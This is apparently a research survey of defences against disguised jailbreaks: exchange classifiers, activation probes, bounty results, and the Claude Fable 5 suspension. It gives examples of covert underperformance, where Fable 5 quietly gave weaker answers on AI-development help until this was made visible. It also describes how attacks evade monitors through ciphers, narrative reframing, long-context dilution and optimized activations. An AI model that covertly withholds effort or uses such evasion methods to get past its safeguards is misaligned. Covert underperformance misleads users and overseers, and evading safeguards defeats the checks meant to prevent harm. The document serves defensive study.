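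OpenAI also checks conversations in two stages, but the first stage screens for subjects rather than attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier picks out content related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. A reasoning model then compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The classifier can flag a disguised conversation without recognizing the attack, but only if it detects the underlying subject, such as biology.

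### How much the exchange classifier helped

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by red teaming, with bounties of up to $25,000 or $35,000 depending on the campaign. Participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to at least six of them, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The table shows the number of serious weaknesses and the number of queries participants sent, with intervals calculated from the counts. The last two columns show the share of ordinary traffic refused and the computation used relative to the old pair.

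| Design | Queries | Serious weaknesses | Per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% | 28% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the old pair, but two events are very little evidence. The intervals treat the weaknesses as rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is $\mu$, the probability of finding exactly $k$ is

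$$
P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!} .
$$

The chance of finding two or fewer is 2.5% if the expected number is 7.22, and the chance of finding two or more is 2.5% if it is 0.24. Dividing these expected numbers by 226 gives the limits of 0.032 and 0.001 per thousand queries. The true rate could therefore be far lower than that of the old pair, or no lower.

A direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. The old pair and the single exchange classifier had 15 serious weaknesses between them. If their true rates were equal, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 about 25% of the time by chance. Pooling the results for the exchange classifier and the two-stage version gives 7 weaknesses in 795,000 queries, and equal rates would produce a result at least that good about 8% of the time. This makes a real improvement more likely but does not establish one. The true uncertainty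 is probably larger, because finding one weakness can help a participant find another.

The designs also differed in ways unrelated to context. The old pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the two exchange designs guarded the more capable Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues do not think this mattered much, because earlier results suggested that a system's resistance depends mainly on its classifiers. But the old output classifier was smaller than the exchange classifier, so some of the gain may have come from checking answers with a better model. For the two-stage test, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards.

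The exchange classifier also refused about half as much ordinary traffic as the old pair, so its apparent advantage did not come from blocking more of everything. The rye and wheat example suggests why context might reduce false alarms, although the larger model could also be responsible for the lower refusal rate.

The time needed to find a universal jailbreak supports the same conclusion, but from even fewer cases. Four of the 13 weaknesses in the old pair worked on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. Only one of the exchange classifier's two weaknesses worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. None of the five weaknesses in the two-stage system did, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore show what its participants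 could do under its rules, and a more skilled or better-equipped attacker could do more. For the production system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with an activation probe, which reads the model's internal activity.

### What disguise costs the attacker

A disguise that gets past the classifiers can still make the answer worse, because the model has to decode the request, work on the problem and disguise its reply at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by giving Claude Opus 4 the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, both in plain form and through two attacks that split the request into pieces and disguised the answer.

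Opus 4 got 74.2% of the plain questions right, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model's lead over guessing fell from about 49 points to 7 under the first attack and 24 under the second.

This loss of accuracy protects especially against novices, because they often cannot tell which parts of an answer are wrong. A defence does not have to block every disguise if the remaining ones make the model unreliable. Answers that need careful reasoning should degrade most, while a model can probably still recall a simple fact through an awkward code.

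Cunningham and colleagues take the difference between the two attacks as a sign that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's performance less. Neither attack made the meaning of the answer depend on the prompt, so the experiment did not measure how much performance drops with the disguise that exchange classifiers were designed to catch. Replacing a few words might reduce performance very little, because the model can otherwise write normally. Better models may also handle disguises more easily, as the title *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* suggests.

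### The effort outside experts need

AISI has measured how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Among models released up to October 2025, they found one for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took over seven hours and a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It links the progress to extra layers of defence, including Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and to faster fixes once jailbreaks are discovered.

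Seven hours is much less than the 27 to 100 hours that Anthropic's bounty participants reported for universal jailbreaks. The figures are not directly comparable, because AISI does not name the two systems and uses its own specialists and scoring. They do show how strongly measured effort depends on the attacker.

Protection also depends on the subject of the request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that AISI took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A classifier trained on a constitution about weapons isn't trained to detect fraud, so a user who wants help with fraud may have to get past only the model's own safety training. A developer could write a constitution for fraud too, but AISI notes that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to guard without blocking harmless requests.

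More capable models are not automatically safer. In a public competition, models' GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted human attackers. AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

Automation could soon make hours of human work a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, the difficulty will depend on computing time and on how many attempts a developer allows before closing an account.

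OpenAI already reports part of its testing in computing time. One portion of the automated red teaming for GPT-6 Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 1,000 specialized chips for more than eight days. That figure counts only the model under attack, not the attacking models. The attackers could see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. The figure shows how thoroughly OpenAI searched, but not how much effort the next jailbreak would take.

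Four outside companies also tested GPT-6 Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A method had to obtain help that the policies forbid and leave the model capable enough to do the work, which excludes disguises that succeed only by making the model much less capable. OpenAI does not say how many hours the companies spent, so their result cannot be compared with AISI's times.

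Without its classifiers, GPT-6 Astra was also much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 97.3% of a fixed set of attacks about high-risk biology, while Sol refused 5.8%. On cybersecurity attacks, the rates were 91.5% and 59.0%. Half of the attacks came from a held-out automated attacker, so the results partly reflect generalization. But OpenAI had collected attacks designed to work on earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

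Fixed disguises seem to be losing their effect on Anthropic's recent models too. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that these disguises almost always failed, and that most of the attacks that still succeeded adapted to the model's responses.

People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that soon after Claude Fable 5 launched, a hacker announced a jailbreak that Anthropic said was not a real one. The model was later suspended because of a request framed as ordinary work. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity, which does not rule out less serious ones.

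According to the same system card, Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless and borderline cybersecurity work. Reading the whole exchange does not remove this problem. Anthropic points out in its framework for judging jailbreaks that a security test and a real attack can involve the same actions and differ in who is doing the work and whether they have permission. A classifier can find a hidden meaning in the conversation, but the conversation usually lacks reliable evidence of the user's identity or authority.

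## Monitors that read the model's internal activity

A language model has to work out what a coded request means before it can give a useful answer. That meaning should then be present in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes the text, even if the text looks like nonsense. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these activations instead of the text. Because it uses the protected model's own interpretation, it may catch disguises that a separate guard cannot decode.

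A probe can detect a disguised request only if the request's meaning appears at the layers and tokens the probe reads. If a model decodes the request gradually as it writes, its activations at the end of the prompt may not yet contain the full meaning. The request also has to produce activations similar to those of the harmful examples in the probe's training data. It may not, since even the refusal direction carries over only partly to some languages.

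### What a probe computes

The simplest probe is linear. For each token $t$, it computes a score $z_t$ and a probability $p_t$ that the conversation is harmful:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= w^\top h_t + b \\
p_t &= \sigma(z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ is an equally long list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and $b$ to get a score. With only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1 and 0.5, and $b = −2.5$, the score would be 2 − 0.5 − 2.5 = −1 and the probability $\sigma(−1)$, or about 0.27. A real probe does this with thousands of activations. Developers train $w$ and $b$ on labelled conversations and leave the language model unchanged.

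Probes need very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would take about 8 billion, or over 20,000 times as many.

### Training Anthropic's probe

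The production system that Anthropic described in January 2026 screens every conversation with a linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues developed the method on Claude Sonnet 4, joining the activations from all its layers into one list. In their tests, about 1.4% of attacks got past this probe, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

A single odd token can score high in a harmless conversation, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average score over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 20%. The first token alone would have given over 99.9%. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

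The training labels cause another problem because, as with the first-generation output classifier, each text has only one label but the probe scores every token. A conversation that ends with weapons advice may open with an ordinary chemistry question, and many harmless conversations open the same way. If training applied the label equally to every token, the probe would learn to treat the opening question as suspicious.

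Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the most suspicious tokens the most weight in the loss:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar z_t &= \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k} \\
a_t &= \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_u \exp(\bar z_u)} \\
\mathcal{L} &= \sum_t a_t\, \ell\bigl(\sigma(\bar z_t),\, y\bigr)
\end{aligned}
$$

The average score at token $t$ is $\bar z_t$, and $a_t$ is that token's weight. The weights in a conversation add up to 1. The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, and $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label.

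Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening, but only one becomes harmful. For simplicity, the probe gives each conversation two scores, one for the opening and one for the ending. It classifies both endings correctly, scoring the harmful one at 4 and the harmless one at −4. The table shows the average loss over the two conversations for two possible scores on the shared opening.

| Score for the shared opening | Probability of harm | Loss with equal weights | Loss with suspicious tokens weighted |
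|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| −4 | 2% | 1.018 | 0.019 |

With equal weights, the loss is lower when the probe gives the opening a score between harmless and harmful. A score of −4 is correct for the harmless conversation but adds a large loss in the harmful one, where the label is 1. With the new weights, the opening of the harmful conversation counts for only 0.03% of that conversation's loss, because the ending scores much higher. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in loss. If it gave a high score to any part of a harmless conversation, that part would dominate the loss and training would lower the score.

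Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. Nobody had adapted these stored attacks to the probe. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of their two separate classifiers and nearly as many as the larger one, which they built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

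### The production system

In the full system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passes suspicious conversations to an exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

$$
z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}
$$

If the probe gives a score of 1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8. A strongly negative score from the classifier can therefore outweigh a mildly suspicious score from the probe.

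Anthropic measured the system's refusal rate and computation in a shadow deployment, in which a system makes decisions on real traffic without acting on them. In December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The whole system used about 3.5% as much computation as the old pair of input and output classifiers, and about an eighth as much as the two-stage system without a probe.

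Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and it did not yield sufficiently detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. This is a rate of 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, the lowest of the four designs that Anthropic tested. Because the rate is based on a single weakness, its 95% interval is wide, from 0.0001 to 0.028. A result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time if the new system were as easy to break as the old pair, and about 50% of the time if it were as easy to break as the two-stage system without a probe. There is therefore much stronger evidence for the saving in computation than for any gain in security. The results also combine all kinds of attack, so they do not show how the probe handles codes.

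Later versions may face harder tests. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It marked this goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with bounties it ran from April to September.

### Codes taught through fine-tuning

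*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) is the most direct test of probes on coded requests. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer can abuse this by uploading coded data that passes a filter as harmless but teaches the model to answer harmful requests written in that code.

Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of Llama 3.1 70B, some on ordinary skills, such as answering questions about proteins, and others on a code. A single linear probe read one middle layer of each copy at the last token of the input. The researchers trained the probe on copies that had learned four of the codes and held out three other codes for testing. The table shows the share of harmful requests in the held-out codes that each of four monitors caught.

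| Held-out code | OpenAI's moderation filter | A prompted Claude model | The fine-tuned model itself | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of a letter-substitution code from training | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| New version of a hidden-message code from training | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Code from a family absent from training | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The probe did well on all three codes, including the one from a new family, and was the only monitor above 90% on the hidden-message code. Its accuracy was at least 99.6% on copies with ordinary skills, where the test included harmless and harmful requests in plain language.

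Every coded request in this test was harmful, because Youstra and colleagues did not define what harmless use of the code-trained models would be. A probe that simply recognized coded text would therefore have scored just as well. The high scores of the Claude model and the fine-tuned models have the same problem, because their instructions explicitly told them to reject encrypted messages. These problems weaken the comparison with the eight-code experiment, whose results look much worse because safety training on one code often failed on the next.

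When trained only on plain text, the probe detected few harmful requests in unfamiliar codes. Adding a single family of codes to its training greatly improved detection. This also fits both explanations, since the probe may have learned either how harmful meaning appears in coded text or how to spot the code. Testing it on harmless coded requests would distinguish the two, as it did for the guards in the BELLS-O comparison.

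Youstra and colleagues also removed the direction that the probe used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this hundreds of times. The first 100 directions each separated harmful from harmless inputs almost perfectly, and directions up to about the 300th did better than chance. The activations may therefore encode harmfulness along many separate directions, and a single linear probe uses only one of them. Some of these directions might instead reflect superficial differences between the two groups of inputs.

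An ordinary jailbreak differs from this setting in ways that could make a probe's job harder or easier:

- Fine-tuning gives the model thorough practice in a code, so its activations probably represent the meaning of a coded request by the end of the input. A user who only sends prompts has to rely on codes the model already knows or explain a new one. The model may then decode the request piece by piece, after the point where this probe takes its reading.
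- Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the probe has to work on a model that an attacker has altered. In an ordinary chat, the model stays the same.

Youstra and colleagues left codes in ordinary prompts to future work. They did not test adaptive attacks either.

### Training on plain requests alone

A newer defence seems to need no examples of disguised requests. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's internal activity instead of monitoring it. The method selects a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. While the model reads the prompt, the method multiplies each selected head's output by a factor between 0.2 and 5. It is trained to choose these factors for each prompt so that the model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. The model's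 parameters do not change.

They trained the method for five open models with only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples per model. The models rejected an average of 96.4% of the harmful test prompts when the harmful examples were all plain requests, and 96.6% when they came equally from plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak. The undefended models rejected 71.2%. In both cases, the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the models refused rose only from 8.6% to about 10%.

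None of the nine groups of test prompts used codes or translation. One group contained plain harmful requests, another contained jailbreaks written by people, six came from methods that optimize strings of tokens, and one came from a model that rewrites requests automatically. Most of these leave the harmful request readable, so the activations may resemble those for a plain request. The result is consistent with the plain-text probe's poor performance on unfamiliar codes, and it provides little evidence about word-game jailbreaks. When Obidov and colleagues adapted two of the attacks to the defended models, the average rejection rate was 85.2%, compared with 59.2% without the defence.

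### Long prompts and stories in tests on Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how well probes work when the input differs from their training data in other ways. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these read only the user's input. The training prompts were short because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much.

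In the long tests, the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary computer code. This defeats a probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt. If 20 tokens of a request score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1. The researchers' preferred design instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, so a window inside the request would score 10.

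Taking the highest score creates the opposite risk, since a long prompt has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If each of 900,000 windows had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt would be flagged 59% of the time. The table shows how several designs handled this trade-off. The first four columns of figures give the share of attacks missed, and the last gives the share of long harmless prompts flagged. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

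| Monitor | Short attacks | Long attacks | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as narratives | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, using only the highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
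| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The window design nearly solved the problem of length, but it still missed 42.5% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, about five times its miss rate on short, direct attacks. Kramár and colleagues used a model to check that the rewritten attacks still drew harmful answers.

The probe that used only its highest scores caught nearly all the narratives, which suggests that some tokens in them do produce suspicious activations. But it also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Reading the activations helps less when the words are already clear and the hard part is telling an attacker from someone with a legitimate reason to ask.

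As at Anthropic, probes worked best with a language model as a second stage. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every case. The margins of error overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini, although Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

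### Attacks optimized against the probe

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that optimized attacks could reduce a probe's detection rate for harmful requests from 100% to 0% while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time. A harmful request therefore need not produce the activation patterns that a probe has learned to detect.

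The strongest of these attacks require white-box access, which lets the attacker inspect the model's parameters and internal activity. A weaker kind, which only partly fooled the probes, requires the model's output scores and the probe's score. Users of a commercial chat service normally have none of this access, though they can see when the service blocks an answer. Someone who has the model's parameters can usually run it without any probe. The white-box result is therefore best treated as a worst case, and the bounty programmes give a better idea of what ordinary users can do.

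Bailey and colleagues also found that probes trained without any jailbreaks usually caught at least 90% of ordinary ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. Some monitor designs resisted the optimized attacks better than others, and evading a monitor made the model worse at writing correct database queries. An attacker who evades a monitor to get help with difficult work may therefore get poorer answers.

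Interest in reading activations is also growing because models may become able to decode disguised requests without writing out the steps. In *Deliberative alignment*, o1 decoded a message letter by letter in its written reasoning, where a text monitor could follow it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. If a model can decode a request that way, its text may show only the encoded message, and a monitor would need the activations to find the meaning. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

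## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a request framed as ordinary work

Developers use decoders and activation monitors to recover meaning hidden by a prompt's wording, but some disguised requests contain no hidden words. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, to identify security flaws in software by framing the request as routine code work. The US government restricted the model in response, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide for nearly three weeks.

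### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that model finds and exploits security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software.

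Separate classifiers guard Fable 5. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards. Opus 4.8 cannot reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

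A flagged user still gets an answer, so a false alarm costs less than a refusal would, and the developer can afford to flag more. A simple model shows by how much. Let $p$ be the probability that the user means harm, $C$ the cost to an honest user of losing the stronger model's answer, and $H$ the extra damage an attacker could do with that answer. Withholding it is worthwhile when

$$
p\,H > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}.
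$$

Suppose $H$ is 999 and an honest user loses 1 from an outright refusal. The developer should then refuse when $p$ is above 1 in 1,000. If an answer from the weaker model reduces the user's loss to 0.2 and $H$ stays the same, the threshold falls to about 1 in 5,000. But if the weaker model can give an attacker the same help, $H$ is zero and rerouting the request achieves nothing.

Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that it considered probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it larger than in any earlier launch.

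Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI, but there the model gave weaker answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected and Anthropic agreed within a day to make these limits visible. A visible notice lets an honest user rephrase the question or use another tool, but it also shows an attacker which wordings set off the classifier.

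Fable 5 did well in pre-release tests of disguised requests. One of Anthropic's partners asked it for help planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, both plainly and with 30 published jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of these single-message requests. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours also found no universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. The partner's requests were all openly harmful once any disguise was removed, so its test did not cover requests that look legitimate even on a careful reading.

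### What Amazon found and why officials acted

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security researcher and the founder of Luta Security, who describes it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. The model refused a direct request for a security review but cooperated when they framed the job as routine code work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing repairs to the code.

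Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This is consistent with Moussouris's description, because one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop.

Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon also called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called them that night or the next morning. Amazon has said little about its reasons beyond a spokesperson's statement that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

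On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

In the letter imposing the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, made the administration's case publicly the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports him saying that the jailbreak bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and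 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix the problem.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

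### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic called the bypass narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that if every company had to recall a model over a finding like this, nearly all new releases would stop.

Anthropic later found in its own tests that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model from 2025. Moussouris also thought the report did not justify the controls, and dozens of security experts signed an open letter against them, according to CyberScoop. Most of the signatories had not seen the report.

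The comparison is good evidence that the researchers obtained little that an attacker could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the same framing could obtain. The report used known and planted vulnerabilities, and Anthropic does not describe trying the framing on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model could find. Officials had some reason to worry that the framing would work there too, since Anthropic had said that such abilities were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Anthropic was judging the harm Amazon had demonstrated, while Sacks was considering what the bypass might allow.

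### The same words from defenders and attackers

Honest programmers send requests like the Amazon researchers' every day. The table summarizes how Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to treat different kinds of security work. "Dual use" describes work that is useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
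| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known vulnerabilities | Allow, apart from false alarms |

A request to repair some code could belong in any of the last three rows, depending on what is wrong with the code and how hard the flaw is to find. The user may not know this when sending the request, and the classifier may be unable to determine it until the model has done the work.

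An exchange classifier takes the answer into account as well as the request, but it still has to estimate whether other models would have found the same flaw. The answer is also useful to both defenders and attackers, because attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a security patch. Rewarding safe answers instead of judging prompts works best when a less detailed answer still helps the honest user, but a programmer who needs a repair can't do much with a general overview.

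When attackers and defenders send the same requests, $p$ in the simple model stays equal to the share of senders who are attackers. If that share is 1 in 10,000, a classifier that diverts all of these requests diverts 9,999 honest ones for every one from an attacker. Analysing the text more accurately would not improve this ratio, so the developer needs evidence from outside the text.

Some of that evidence could come from checking who the user is. Anthropic expects to keep blocking high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Glasswing already limits access to Mythos 5 in this way on a small scale. Anthropic also began keeping data from these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A series of repairs to one company's stolen code might look suspicious even if each request looks ordinary.

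### What the new classifier blocks

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker.

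That figure covers one technique. Anthropic has not published results for related framings, which would be the equivalent of a held-out attack. Those results matter because a small change to a disguise can undo most of the protection, as in the eight-code experiment. A classifier for a whole kind of behaviour may generalize better than the protection in that experiment did. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which suggests that it reacts to more than the exact wording Amazon used but does not prove that it catches more harmful requests.

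The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says the centre's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. That judgement includes the version Amazon had bypassed, and it does not show how much the new classifier added.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. Rerouting may therefore have withheld very little in the cases Amazon reported, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervened. The classifier could still be useful for vulnerabilities that Fable 5 can find but Opus 4.8 cannot, where $H$ is large.

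Anthropic has not said how many more legitimate requests the new classifier flags. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging. She argues that few of the organizations that most need AI's help will ever qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use foreign and open models. Her argument is strongest for simple vulnerabilities, which those models can also find. For the hardest ones, blocking Fable 5 could deny attackers help they cannot easily get elsewhere, but it also denies that help to defenders.

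Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which may bring related framings to light. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises this openness but notes that the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic's earlier bounties paid up to $35,000, so the lack of payment may mean that fewer skilled people take part.

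### A shared scale for severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious the bypass was. Anthropic therefore proposed a common standard and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the standard to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws.

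The first draft, from July 2026, covers only cybersecurity. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
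- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

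The scale measures capability gain against current tools, so the same model behaviour can get different ratings at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool did would have received a high rating, but one that leads a model to find it today gets level 0 because every scanner already detects it.

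An older scale from 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for reporting AI vulnerabilities, has no such comparison. *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 40% of the weight to the share of tested developers and models that a jailbreak affects, and splits the rest equally between its flexibility across subjects and the danger of its results. A jailbreak that works on every tested model gets at least 4 points out of 10, even if the answers give an attacker nothing new.

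If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the bypass would probably score level 0, because weaker models could do the same work. An official who expected the same framing to expose harder vulnerabilities would score the capability gain higher. Both sides could have used the scale to see where they disagreed, but they would have had to test the framing on harder code to settle it.

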